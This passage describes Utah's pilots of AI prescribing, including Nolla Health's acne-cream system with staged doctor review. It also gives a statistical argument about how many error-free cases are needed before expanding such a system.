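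Utah has since changed the drug list and its approach to new pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, though the slides mention only one. In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to prescribe eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review its first 100 patients before the prescriptions go out, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before it was approved, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews.

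If there were no serious errors among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. That may be low enough to justify the next stage of testing for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for a system that tells breathless people to stay at home.
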